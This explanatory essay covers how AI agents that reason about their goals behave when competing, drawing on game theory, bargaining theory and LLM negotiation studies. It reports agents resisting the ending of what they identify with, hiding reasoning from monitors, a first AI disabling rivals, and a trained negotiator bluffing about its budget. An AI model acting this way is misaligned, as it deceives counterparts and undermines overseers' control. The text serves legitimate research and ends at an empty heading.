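# How AI agents that reason about their goals behave when many of them compete

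## What does it mean for an agent to reason about its goals, and what changes when others do the same?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Many current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on text, and then trained further, to write, plan and use software tools. A user typically gives the agent a task in a sentence or two, and the agent has to work out the rest. *Goal reasoning* is the part of that work in which the agent thinks explicitly about what its goals are, how they rank, and whether to keep, reinterpret or drop them. Its top-level goal is the one it treats as the reason for all its others, which are its subgoals.

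A single agent that reasons about its goals matters mainly to the people who deploy it. When several such agents have comparable power and partly conflicting goals, they also have to take one another into account. Language-model agents already bargain, set prices and share resources in experiments, and some have fought over a shared codebase when their instructions conflicted. It remains unclear which dispositions (stable tendencies to act in a certain way) do well among other such agents: keeping rules, retaliating, deceiving, conforming, or calculating each case afresh.

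### Goal reasoning in planning research

The term "goal reasoning" is older than language models. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, uses it for agents that keep deliberating about the goals they pursue and may switch to others. A classical planning program, by contrast, receives a starting state, a goal and a model of the available actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, which it cannot change. The ability to change goals is useful when human operators are sometimes out of reach and nobody can specify in advance which goal suits every situation, as with an underwater vehicle that loses contact with its operators for weeks.

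The simplest model in this line of work, goal-driven autonomy, has four steps. The agent compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect, looks for an explanation of any discrepancy, forms a new goal, and decides which of its pending goals to pursue next. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) uses a more elaborate successor to steer a simulated boat that collects tsunami survivors from islands. Waves can knock passengers overboard. If the boat reaches its base with fewer people than expected, it forms the goal of returning to the area it last surveyed. If it meets another survivor on the way, it defers that goal, rescues the survivor, and then resumes the search.

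Such flexibility can be very useful. A controller for simulated combat aircraft that Aha describes won 165 of 200 four-against-four engagements against a controller written by experts, and lost 5. Goal change was only one of its components, so it does not explain the whole result. But these systems cannot reconsider their top-level goal. The boat can choose among delivering, rescuing, searching and surveying because its designers wrote each option as a way to carry out the mission, but it has no way to reason about the purpose of the mission itself.

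### Herd's argument about language models

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, thinks that agents built on language models will reason about their goals. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) imagines "SuperClaude", a well-behaved successor to Anthropic's Claude models that handles long tasks and remembers some of its conclusions. During long tasks, an agent constantly moves between goals and subgoals. For example, it finishes sorting product reviews, asks why it was sorting them, recalls that it was evaluating the product, and continues the evaluation. Developers have good reason to train this habit, since an agent that forgets the larger goal wastes its effort on the subgoal.

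According to Herd, an agent that keeps asking why it is doing something has no natural stopping point. Only a label of some kind marks the user's request as the top-level goal, so the agent can ask why it is pursuing that too. It is unclear what lies above the request, because developers reward behaviour, and whatever goals result are implicit in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

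An older argument holds that no agent has reason to question its final goal, because an agent meant to fetch coffee will fail to do so if it reasons its way to a different goal. Herd accepts this for an agent that knows its goal, but an agent with only a vague idea of its goal has something to gain from examining it. It may consider hypothetical cases far outside its training, such as what its values would imply if it ran the world, and Herd doubts that anyone can predict what it would conclude. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or that harmlessness outranks everything else and requires forcing people to be safe. Memory would let such a conclusion last, and an agent that notices its goals competing for its time has a reason to settle on a ranking and protect it from later revision.

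Herd also sets out reasons for doubt, and takes them seriously:

- A model that starts out nice may settle on nice goals, much as kind children usually become kind adults. Herd answers that people have brain mechanisms for empathy that go on working while they reason, and that language models lack them.
- Training on long tasks penalises an agent for wandering off. The pressure weakens once wandering becomes rare, though, so training may leave little margin for unfamiliar situations.
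- Developers can monitor the agent's written reasoning. Herd expects this to postpone the problem, and he worries about cost-cutting and about agents that learn to hide what they think.
- The agent may conclude that it has no top-level goal and needs none. Herd finds this possible but unstable, because some later task will reward holding on to a goal.

A reader's comment under Herd's post adds a distinction that the argument needs, between reasoning about a goal and changing it. For example, people can question their thirst at length and still be thirsty.

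Herd found no experiment, as of September 2025, that tested the idea directly, but later work tests parts of it. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before any conversation. Over 54 runs the models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these stated values remained even in a run of more than 100 revisions. The models differed far more in when they stopped. Both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent. This counts somewhat against the fear that models quickly lose their values when they reflect on them, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models then behaved.

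Two other experiments are less reassuring. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models keep to an assigned goal better than earlier ones, but still drift when their context contains a record of an agent pursuing a different goal. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goals. The statements expressed no preferences, but each model became more likely to resist the ending of whatever it had learned to identify with.

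None of these experiments showed an agent overturning its top-level goal through its own unprompted reasoning, and *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still describes current systems as predominantly reactive. Hao and Ho's result supports a weaker claim, that how a model interprets itself changes what it does. Similarly modest reasoning is enough to change relations between agents, since an agent need only consider what its instruction is for.

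### How the reading of a goal changes the game

Suppose two firms each send an agent to bid for a city's tram maintenance contract, and each firm tells its agent to "win the contract". If the agents take this instruction literally, winning has a *payoff* of 1 and every other outcome, including a shared contract, has a payoff of 0. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for an agent, judged by its goal. If each agent is equally likely to win, competing gives each an expected payoff of 0.5 and a joint bid gives each 0, so they compete.

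Now suppose each agent considers why its principal, the firm it acts for, wants the contract. A's owner has an idle workshop, and B's owner wants a well-known customer for its scheduling software. Measured in profit, a bidding war would leave the winner with 2 and the loser with 0, so each can expect 1. A joint bid, with A doing repairs and B doing schedules, would bring in 8 to divide, and any division that gives both more than 1 is better for both than a bidding war. The payoffs have changed because the agents interpret their goals differently, while the trams, the firms and the odds are the same as before.

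One reflective agent may even be enough to avoid a fight. If B's agent insists on winning, A's agent can let it sign the contract and have A do the repairs as a subcontractor. But reflection can also make the fight worse, for example if A's agent discovers that its owner wants the contract in order to ruin B. And a deal that suits both firms may cost the city money, which would make it collusion, or cooperation at the expense of a third party.

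Suppose the joint bid succeeds. Each month, each agent can either do its share of the common upkeep or shirk it. The table gives invented monthly payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B does its share | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| A does its share | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A shirks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. If B works, A earns 5 by shirking and 3 by working. If B shirks, A earns 1 by shirking and 0 by working. Shirking is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual shirking is the only equilibrium when they play once, even though each agent would earn 3 instead of 1 if both worked. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. Mutual shirking is the only outcome in the table that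 is not Pareto-efficient.

Repetition can rescue cooperation. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff next month counts against the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next month. Suppose each agent works until the other shirks, and then shirks forever. An agent that keeps working earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that shirks now takes 5 once and 1 in every later month:

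5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Working is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating and the payoff under punishment. At δ = 0.9, steady work is worth 30 and cheating 14, but at δ = 0.3 cheating is worth more, about 5.4 compared with 4.3. The threat is credible because an agent that expects the other to shirk forever does best to shirk too.

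The condition makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Shirking in every month remains an equilibrium at any δ, and under permanent retaliation one accidental lapse ends cooperation for good. If both agents know which month is the last, neither has future cooperation to protect in that month, so both shirk. Cooperating in the month before can't change that, so they shirk then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first month. Language-model agents behaved somewhat like this in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where a known last round made attacks more common. An agent's δ also depends on how it interprets its goal. An agent that reads its goal as this quarter's profit has a low δ, while one that reads it as a lasting place in the city's business has a high δ, so the same payoff table leads them to different choices. Whether an agent that reasons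 this way would keep following a rule such as "do your share" when the rule leaves it worse off is a separate dispute.

### Three problems that look alike

The monthly upkeep is a *collective action* problem. Both agents prefer joint work to joint shirking, but each would like to free-ride on the other. In a *coordination* problem, the agents gain by making compatible choices, and the difficulty is settling on the same arrangement. In a *bargaining* problem, all the agents prefer any of several agreements to none, but they rank those agreements differently. When they divide the 8, for example, A's agent and B's agent may each hold out for 6.

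*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) measures the differences with two quantities. "Greed" is what a player gains by cheating a cooperator instead of cooperating too, and "fear" is what a player loses by cooperating with a cheat instead of cheating too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both are positive, with greed at 2 and fear at 1.

In the Stag Hunt, a standard coordination game, two hunters get 3 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after smaller game gets 2 if the other tries for the stag and 1 if not, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Greed is negative here because abandoning a partner who hunts the stag lowers a hunter's payoff from 3 to 2, so the only reason to avoid the stag is fear of hunting it alone. Each hunter should go for the stag if the chance that the other will do so is above one half. The hunters can therefore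 cooperate without any threat of punishment if each has reason to expect the other to hunt the stag.

Chicken has the opposite pattern. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would prefer the other to swerve. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Greed is positive, and fear is strongly negative because swerving is much better than crashing when the other driver holds course. There is one equilibrium in which A yields and another in which B yields, and each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third, each driver independently holds course with a probability of one in ten, so they crash in one encounter in a hundred on average. Better information about the crash would not settle who should swerve. For the same reason, the tram agents can agree that a bidding war is wasteful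 and still end up in one.

### Why comparable power is an assumption

All of this assumes that the agents are close enough in power that none can impose its will on all the others together. Retaliation deters an agent only if it can hurt that agent. Suppose A is so strong that mutual shirking gives it 2.5 instead of 1. The threshold δ for its cooperation then rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If mutual shirking gives A 3 or more, no δ below 1 is high enough, so the other agent's threat to retaliate cannot make A cooperate.

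Whether advanced AI systems will be comparable in this sense depends partly on timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first system that tries to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. In the simplest version, it succeeds if its attack takes less time than the second system's lag in development plus the time the second system needs to build a defence. With an average lag of 60 units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single dominant system is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. They tentatively think the conditions that favour a single winner are more likely.

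Other papers disagree in the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) instead predicts that the growth of intelligence will be social, with many agents that fork, collaborate and need institutions to govern them.

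## Why can capable agents still fail to strike a bargain?

The tram agents have 8 to divide if they bid jointly and can expect only 1 each if they fight. Any split that gives each more than 1 is better for both than fighting, but each agent wants the larger share. Economists have two classic answers to how they should divide the 8, and much of the argument about AI agents concerns the assumptions behind those answers.

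### Two ways to divide the gains

John Nash's solution, from 1950, starts from the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if bargaining fails. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over that point:

(A's payoff − A's disagreement payoff) × (B's payoff − B's disagreement payoff).

If A gets x of the 8, the product is (x − 1)(7 − x), which is largest at x = 4. Now suppose A would win the bidding war three times in four. The disagreement point moves to 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and the product becomes (x − 1.5)(7.5 − x), which is largest at x = 4.5. A gets a larger share because it would be more likely to win a bidding war, even though the two agents settle without one.

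Nash derived the product from four conditions. No other deal may be better for both agents. If the problem is symmetric, the agents must get the same payoff. The deal must not change when the units or zero point of one agent's payoffs change, or when options that the rule would not have chosen are removed. Only the product meets all four, provided the agents can agree on lotteries between deals. Nash assumed that the agents know each other's payoffs and will keep to what they agree, and he did not model how they reach an agreement.

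Ariel Rubinstein modelled that process in 1982. Two agents take turns to propose a division of a sum of 1. If one refuses, a round passes and it makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by the discount factor δ. Call the proposer's share x. An agent that refuses today becomes the proposer tomorrow and can then expect x, which is worth δx to it now. It will therefore accept δx today and refuse anything less. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest:

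x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9 the first proposer gets about 0.53, and its advantage disappears as δ approaches 1. Differences in patience matter much more. If the proposer's discount factor is a and the other agent's is b, the proposer gets (1 − b)/(1 − ab), which is about 0.69 when a = 0.95 and b = 0.9. An agent that interprets its goal as short-term profit can therefore expect a worse deal.

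In this model the second agent accepts the first offer, so the agents waste nothing. But the result depends on both agents knowing the size of the sum and each other's patience, on there being no deadline, and on neither believing a threat the other would have no reason to carry out. Each must also assume that the other reasons the same way.

### When two fair principles clash

Suppose A and B can choose between two deals. The first gives A 10 and B 4, and the second gives A 7 and B 6. If they choose neither, both get 0.

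| Principle | First deal (10, 4) | Second deal (7, 6) | Preferred deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 14 | 13 | First |
| Largest product | 40 | 42 | Second |
| Largest minimum | 4 | 6 | Second |

If A insists on the deal with the largest total payoff and B insists on the deal with the largest minimum payoff, they get nothing, although each would prefer either deal to none. Both agents have calculated correctly, and both principles are impartial, meaning that each would give the same answer if the agents swapped places.

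The choice of units can also change which deal a principle favours. If B's payoffs are written in units a third the size, the deals become (10, 12) and (7, 18). The sum now favours the second deal and the minimum favours the first, reversing both choices, while the product still favours the second. This gives an agent a reason to prefer the product if it doubts that its payoffs can be compared with another agent's, but not if it thinks both payoffs are simply money.

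Drawing lots doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the agents still have to agree on the odds. The sum is largest when the first deal is certain, the minimum when the second deal is certain, and the product when the first deal has a probability of one third.

### Fearon's causes of war

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about states. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that two mechanisms can still lead rational states to war: they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies the idea of a mutually preferred settlement to advanced AI systems. It defines costly conflict as an outcome that all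 the agents would trade for some other outcome.

A variation on the tram contract shows how private information can prevent a deal. The joint bid is worth 8. Without a deal, A expects 1, and B expects 4 if it has another customer waiting or 1 if it doesn't. Only B knows whether it has one. A can offer B 4, which B will accept in either case, and keep 4 itself. Or A can offer B 1 and keep 7, at the risk that B refuses and leaves A with 1. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B has no other customer, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.2 to A, which is more than 4, so A should make it. In the other 30 per cent of cases, B refuses and they end up with 5 between them instead of 8. B can't prevent this by telling A about the customer, because it would say the same if there were no customer. A more intelligent agent in A's position, with the same information, would make the same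 offer.

Commitment fails most clearly when power is shifting. Suppose A and B are fighting over a contract that pays 10 a year for two years. The winner of a fight takes everything that remains, and fighting costs each side 2. A would win this year with a probability of 0.8 but next year with a probability of only 0.2. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14 to A. Fighting next year would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0, so B will then have no reason to give A anything. Even if B gives up all of this year's 10, A does better by fighting now. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 15 for A and 5 for B to fighting now, which is worth only 2 to B. But B would have to hand over 5 next year, and A has no reason to believe B will.

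Fearon considered a third cause, stakes that the parties cannot divide, such as a holy site. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains that he found it less convincing because the parties usually have other issues to trade and can always draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, because the parties could draw lots but the loser might then fight anyway. Powell also thought that private information explains long wars badly, which makes sense, since years of fighting should teach each side how strong the other is.

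Greater intelligence removes some of these causes more easily than others. Indivisible stakes are little problem for agents that can bind themselves, since they can draw lots and abide by the result. Intelligence does not give an agent that ability, however, so in the contract example a cleverer B would still keep the money next year. Being software may help more than being clever. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that an AI could deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

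Private information is a harder case to judge, because a more capable agent is better both at working out what the other side is hiding and at bluffing. In the tram example, B needs proof that its other customer exists. Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study whether computer agents that are transparent to one another could solve the problem by disclosing what they know on certain conditions. Such transparency may be hard to achieve. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts information failures between AI systems and people because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Two AI systems built by rival developers would presumably have some of the same trouble with each other.

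### Disagreement with nothing hidden

Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that better technology has solved both of Fearon's problems, so commitments are fully credible and there is no private information. Conflict is still possible under these assumptions. In the clash between (10, 4) and (7, 6), both agents knew all the payoffs and could have kept any promise, yet they got nothing.

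*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) describes the choice of which AI agent to deploy as a move in a game between the principals. Ideally, the outcome would be best by some reasonable measure of everyone's welfare, and no principal would gain by deploying a different agent. If the principals all say they will deploy agents that meet these conditions, they can have some confidence in the result. But several sets of agents may meet the conditions, each by a different measure of welfare, and if each principal chooses its agent from a different set, the agents may be incompatible.

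Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that this problem would affect even superintelligent agents. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe yet came close to one, and he doubts that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid it. Bargaining skill helps an agent pursue the settlement it wants, but it doesn't ensure that two agents want the same settlement when several are reasonable. An agent could avoid deadlock by accepting any efficient deal the other side proposes, but Torges points out that this would make it very easy to exploit.

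Torges calls a related difficulty the prior selection problem. A *prior* is what an agent believes before it sees the evidence. The standard theory of games with private information assumes that the agents know each other's priors, but separately built agents may not have similar ones. Suppose two agents want a prize of 10, and each would lose 1 by fighting, whoever wins. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from fighting, and no division of 10 gives both of them 6. Because their priors differ, they could show each other all their data and still disagree. Torges suggests that in systems trained by machine learning, priors could depend on the random numbers that training starts from or on the opponents an agent happened to meet.

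Torges finds a suggestive parallel in people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent of the money, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies of play between cultures find that people cooperate less than they do within their own culture, but Torges treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers would have the same effect.

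Optimists doubt that such capable agents would fail in this way. Both agents can see that fighting is wasteful, so optimists expect them to find a way to avoid it. They could estimate the odds of a fight and split the prize accordingly, or discuss which conditions a fair rule should satisfy. An agent can also make unfair demands unprofitable without always refusing them. Suppose B thinks that 5 out of 10 is fair and A demands 7. If B accepts with a probability of 0.7, the demand is worth only 4.9 to A on average, so A does better by asking for 5.

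This last proposal is good, and it limits the damage even when it doesn't work. If A sincerely believes that 7 is fair and won't move, they still reach a deal seven times in ten. But the proposal deters A only if A chooses its demand in response to B's policy. B fixed its policy in advance so that nobody could pressure it into a worse deal, and A may have done the same. Splitting according to each agent's odds of winning a fight has a similar weakness. It is only one of many splits that both agents prefer to fighting, and the agent that gets less from it can hold out for another.

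Torges argues more generally that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". Whatever procedure the agents use to choose a principle will favour one of them, so they have to bargain over the procedure too. He accepts that many advanced agents might be reasonable enough to settle on a compromise, but he sees no guarantee that training will select for this. He would rather have developers deal with the problem early, while they don't yet know which arrangement would favour them. The optimists seem right to me about agents that can talk before they fix their demands, but their case is much weaker for agents whose training has already fixed them.

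### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested this kind of failure on small learning programs. They use "normative disagreement" to mean a disagreement over the principle for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone. They imagined two companies that train agents separately and deploy them without consulting each other, so they compared agents that had trained together with agents that first met after training.

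Two of their games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, had one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. Each player gains 1 for any coin they take but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their own colour. The other two games were bargaining problems. One was a repeated version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which both players get 0 if they choose different concerts. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach has the larger total payoff, Stravinsky has the larger minimum payoff, and a fair coin toss between them maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs. The other was a variant of the Coin Game in which the most productive way to cooperate benefits one player more than the other.

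They used two existing learning methods designed to produce cooperation. One, called LOLA, takes into account how its own behaviour will affect what the other player learns. The other, a form of tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and punishes the other player for departing from it.

In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had never played each other generally cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they used the same measure of welfare and much worse if they used different ones. LOLA has no explicit measure of welfare, and its separate training runs in the concert game settled on different concerts, so even two LOLA agents could clash. In the modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agent sometimes punished the other player for cheating when that player was only following a different impartial principle.

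Stastny and colleagues then built a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can switch between principles. It has a list of acceptable measures of welfare and starts with one. If the other player's behaviour fits a different measure on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the measures. In the concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no measure in common.

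The modified Coin Game showed a similar gain. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of players from 0, a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, the best possible result by one of the measures in use. Pairs scored 0.82 when both players accepted only the largest sum. When the second player instead accepted only a measure that penalises inequality, the score was 0.12, and when it accepted either measure, the score was 0.69.

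However, a flexible agent that accepts two principles will end up following the other player's favourite if the other accepts only one. This gives each agent a reason to be stubborn, but two stubborn agents will again fail to agree. The concert game shows why no design avoids this problem entirely. Suppose player 1 uses a policy from an equilibrium with payoffs (4, 1), and player 2 uses one from an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). Player 1 cannot get more than 2, because that is the most anyone can get against player 2's policy. Likewise, player 2 cannot get more than 1 against player 1's policy. At best they end up with (2, 1), which is worse than either agreement. To do better against unfamiliar opponents, an agent has to give up its equilibrium policy, which opens it to exploitation.

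These simple agents had exact information about each other's rewards, could not talk, and chose from a short list the researchers had written. Language models can discuss what is fair, and their training data includes a great deal about how people do so.

### How language models negotiate

Language models usually reach a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year and haggled with its suppliers. Every model reached a deal in at least 96 per cent of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. This excludes the 10.9 per cent of negotiations that models opened and then abandoned. The models differed much more in the prices they got. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81.1 per cent of the available bargaining range, while Kimi K2.6 kept 59.6 per cent. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the type of supplier.

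*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated supply chains, where agents with private information captured most of the possible gains but, unlike the agents in Rubinstein's model, took a while to agree. How they split the gains depended on which company had made the language model. The study also varied the retail price, which changed how much there was to gain, with 240 negotiations per model at each price. An agent that calculates should bargain harder when more is at stake, while one that follows a habit from training should keep taking about the same percentage. The split stayed fairly stable for OpenAI's largest model in the test, which looks like habit, but shifted in the buyer's favour for two smaller ones, so the evidence is mixed.

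An agent that holds out for a better price can lose some deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller. It kept 72.6 per cent of the gains when it reached a deal, but its deal rate of 91.7 per cent was the lowest of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, closed its deals quickly and got only 24.3 per cent of the gains.

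These models learned to negotiate mostly as a by-product of learning to be helpful. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained one for the purpose. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Here a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, played a buyer with a secret budget, and the seller had a secret cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

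(budget − price)/(budget − cost),

so it earned 1 for paying only the seller's cost and 0 for spending its whole budget. It also earned 0 if there was no deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget. The training set had 802 real products, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing.

At first the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, and between the 12th and 20th rounds of training its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers until sellers came back. Later it lowered them again, but by then it had learned to keep sellers talking, and it closed about 90 per cent of the possible deals.

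One test item had a list price of $70, and the buyer had a budget of $56. Before training, the buyer offered $50 and then went straight to $56. After training, it opened at $10, told the seller "I can go no higher", and closed at $30, although its budget allowed $26 more. Nobody had instructed it to bluff, but the reward depended only on the price and the rules, so a successful bluff about its budget increased the reward. Fearon described this incentive to misrepresent private information.

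A second study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained the same model as a seller. It negotiated separately with three buyers, whose secret budgets were roughly 50 per cent, 75 per cent and slightly over 100 per cent of the list price. The seller could send only seven messages in total and at most three to any buyer, so it had to find the buyer with the largest budget without using up its messages. The buyers came from the earlier training, and all of them opened at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price to hide their budgets. The seller's reward was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, with a penalty of −1 for selling below cost.

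Over 72 training steps, the seller first learned not to sell at a loss, then to close more deals, though at poor prices. It learned to find the richest buyer and hold out for a better price only after about step 30. In the test, it made 99.5 per cent of its sales to the richest buyer. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, contacted more buyers on average but made only 38.2 per cent of its sales to the richest one. It seems to have collected information about the buyers without using it well.

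The table compares the trained agents with OpenAI models that had no special training in negotiation and were set to reason at length. It includes tests with less familiar opponents.

| Test | Trained agent: reward | Trained agent: deals closed | OpenAI model: reward | OpenAI model: deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, familiar seller | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.402 (GPT-5.4) | 91.8% |
| Buyer, GPT-5.4 as seller | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0.182 (GPT-5.4) | 91.4% |
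| Seller, three familiar buyers | 0.580 | 82.8% | 0.123 (GPT-5.1) | 68.0% |
| Seller, five varied buyers | 0.540 | 70.7% | 0.400 (GPT-5.1) | 95.1% |

The trained agent earned more than the OpenAI model in every test. It closed at least as many deals with familiar opponents, but far fewer with less familiar ones. Torges predicted something like this when he wrote that a system will usually do well against counterparts similar to those it met in training. The comparison tests his idea only imperfectly, because the budgets, the number of messages and the opening offers also differed in the five-buyer market. Judged by earnings, the lost deals were not a mistake, since holding out still earned the trained agent more.

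The trained buyer's success depended partly on opponents that made concessions. When the researchers told the seller to refuse nearly all offers, the buyer's reward fell to 0.117, though GPT-5.4 did worse, with a reward of about zero. In the three-buyer market, one buyer could always afford the full list price, which was above the seller's cost, so a profitable deal was always possible. The trained seller, facing buyers that had also learned to bargain hard, still missed such a deal about one time in six. Each study trained only one side while the other stayed fixed, so neither shows how often two agents would deadlock if both kept learning to hold out.

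## What can an agent gain by binding itself or changing its own goals?

The trained buyer could bluff because the seller could not see its budget. A buyer that really had only $30 could have shown the seller its account instead, and a seller with costs below $30 would have done best to accept that amount. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in 1960 that a bargainer can gain by making a *commitment*, which means giving up some of its own options in a way that the other side sees and believes is final.

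### Splitting ten units

Suppose a proposer and a responder play the ultimatum game with 10 indivisible units. A responder that cares only about how many units it gets will accept 1, because refusing would leave it with nothing. A proposer that knows this offers 1 and keeps 9.

Now suppose the responder changes itself so that it rejects any offer under 4, and the proposer can see this change. The proposer then does best to offer 4 and keep 6. The responder gets three more units than before, which is a gain even by its old goal, and it never has to carry out its threat.

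The proposer can bind itself too. If it fixes its share at 7 while the responder is unchanged, the responder can choose only between 3 and nothing, so it does best to accept 3. But if both have bound themselves, the responder rejects the 3 and both get nothing. The table lists the proposer's units first.

| | Responder stays as it was | Responder rejects anything under 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer chooses freely | 9, 1 | 6, 4 |
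| Proposer has fixed its share at 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

If one agent is going to bind itself, the proposer and the responder would each prefer to be that agent. The proposer gets 7 by going first and 6 by going second, and the responder gets 4 by going first and 3 by going second.

Suppose each agent tries to bind itself first, but there is a short delay before either can see what the other has done. Each succeeds 47.5 per cent of the time, and the loser adapts to the winner. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, both bind themselves before either notices, and both get nothing. The proposer can expect 0.475 × 7 + 0.475 × 6 ≈ 6.2 from trying, compared with 6 from standing aside. The responder can expect 0.475 × 4 + 0.475 × 3 ≈ 3.3, compared with 3. Both therefore do better by trying, despite the risk. The proposer would stand aside only if the chance of both binding themselves rose above about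 8 per cent.

### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He discusses case-by-case maximisers, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who will probably give in without retaliating, and they give in to threats they believe unless they have a reputation to protect. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other.

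Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time, because it can't yield to a commitment it doesn't know about. This gives an agent a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other side, when it is most likely to choose badly. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than Nash's solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Years later they meet and end up at war, although each meant only to protect itself.

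People rarely manage commitments this drastic. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. Software may be able to bind itself by altering its code. He also suspects that some AI systems will be harder to retaliate against than people and will care less about their reputations. He described his claims as weakly held when he published them, but later added that they had held up over time.

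Greater transparency could help by making simultaneous commitments less likely. Clifton points out that a country under close watch will find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret. But transparency could also hurt by giving agents more reason to commit. In a game of chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it.

### Ways out of the race

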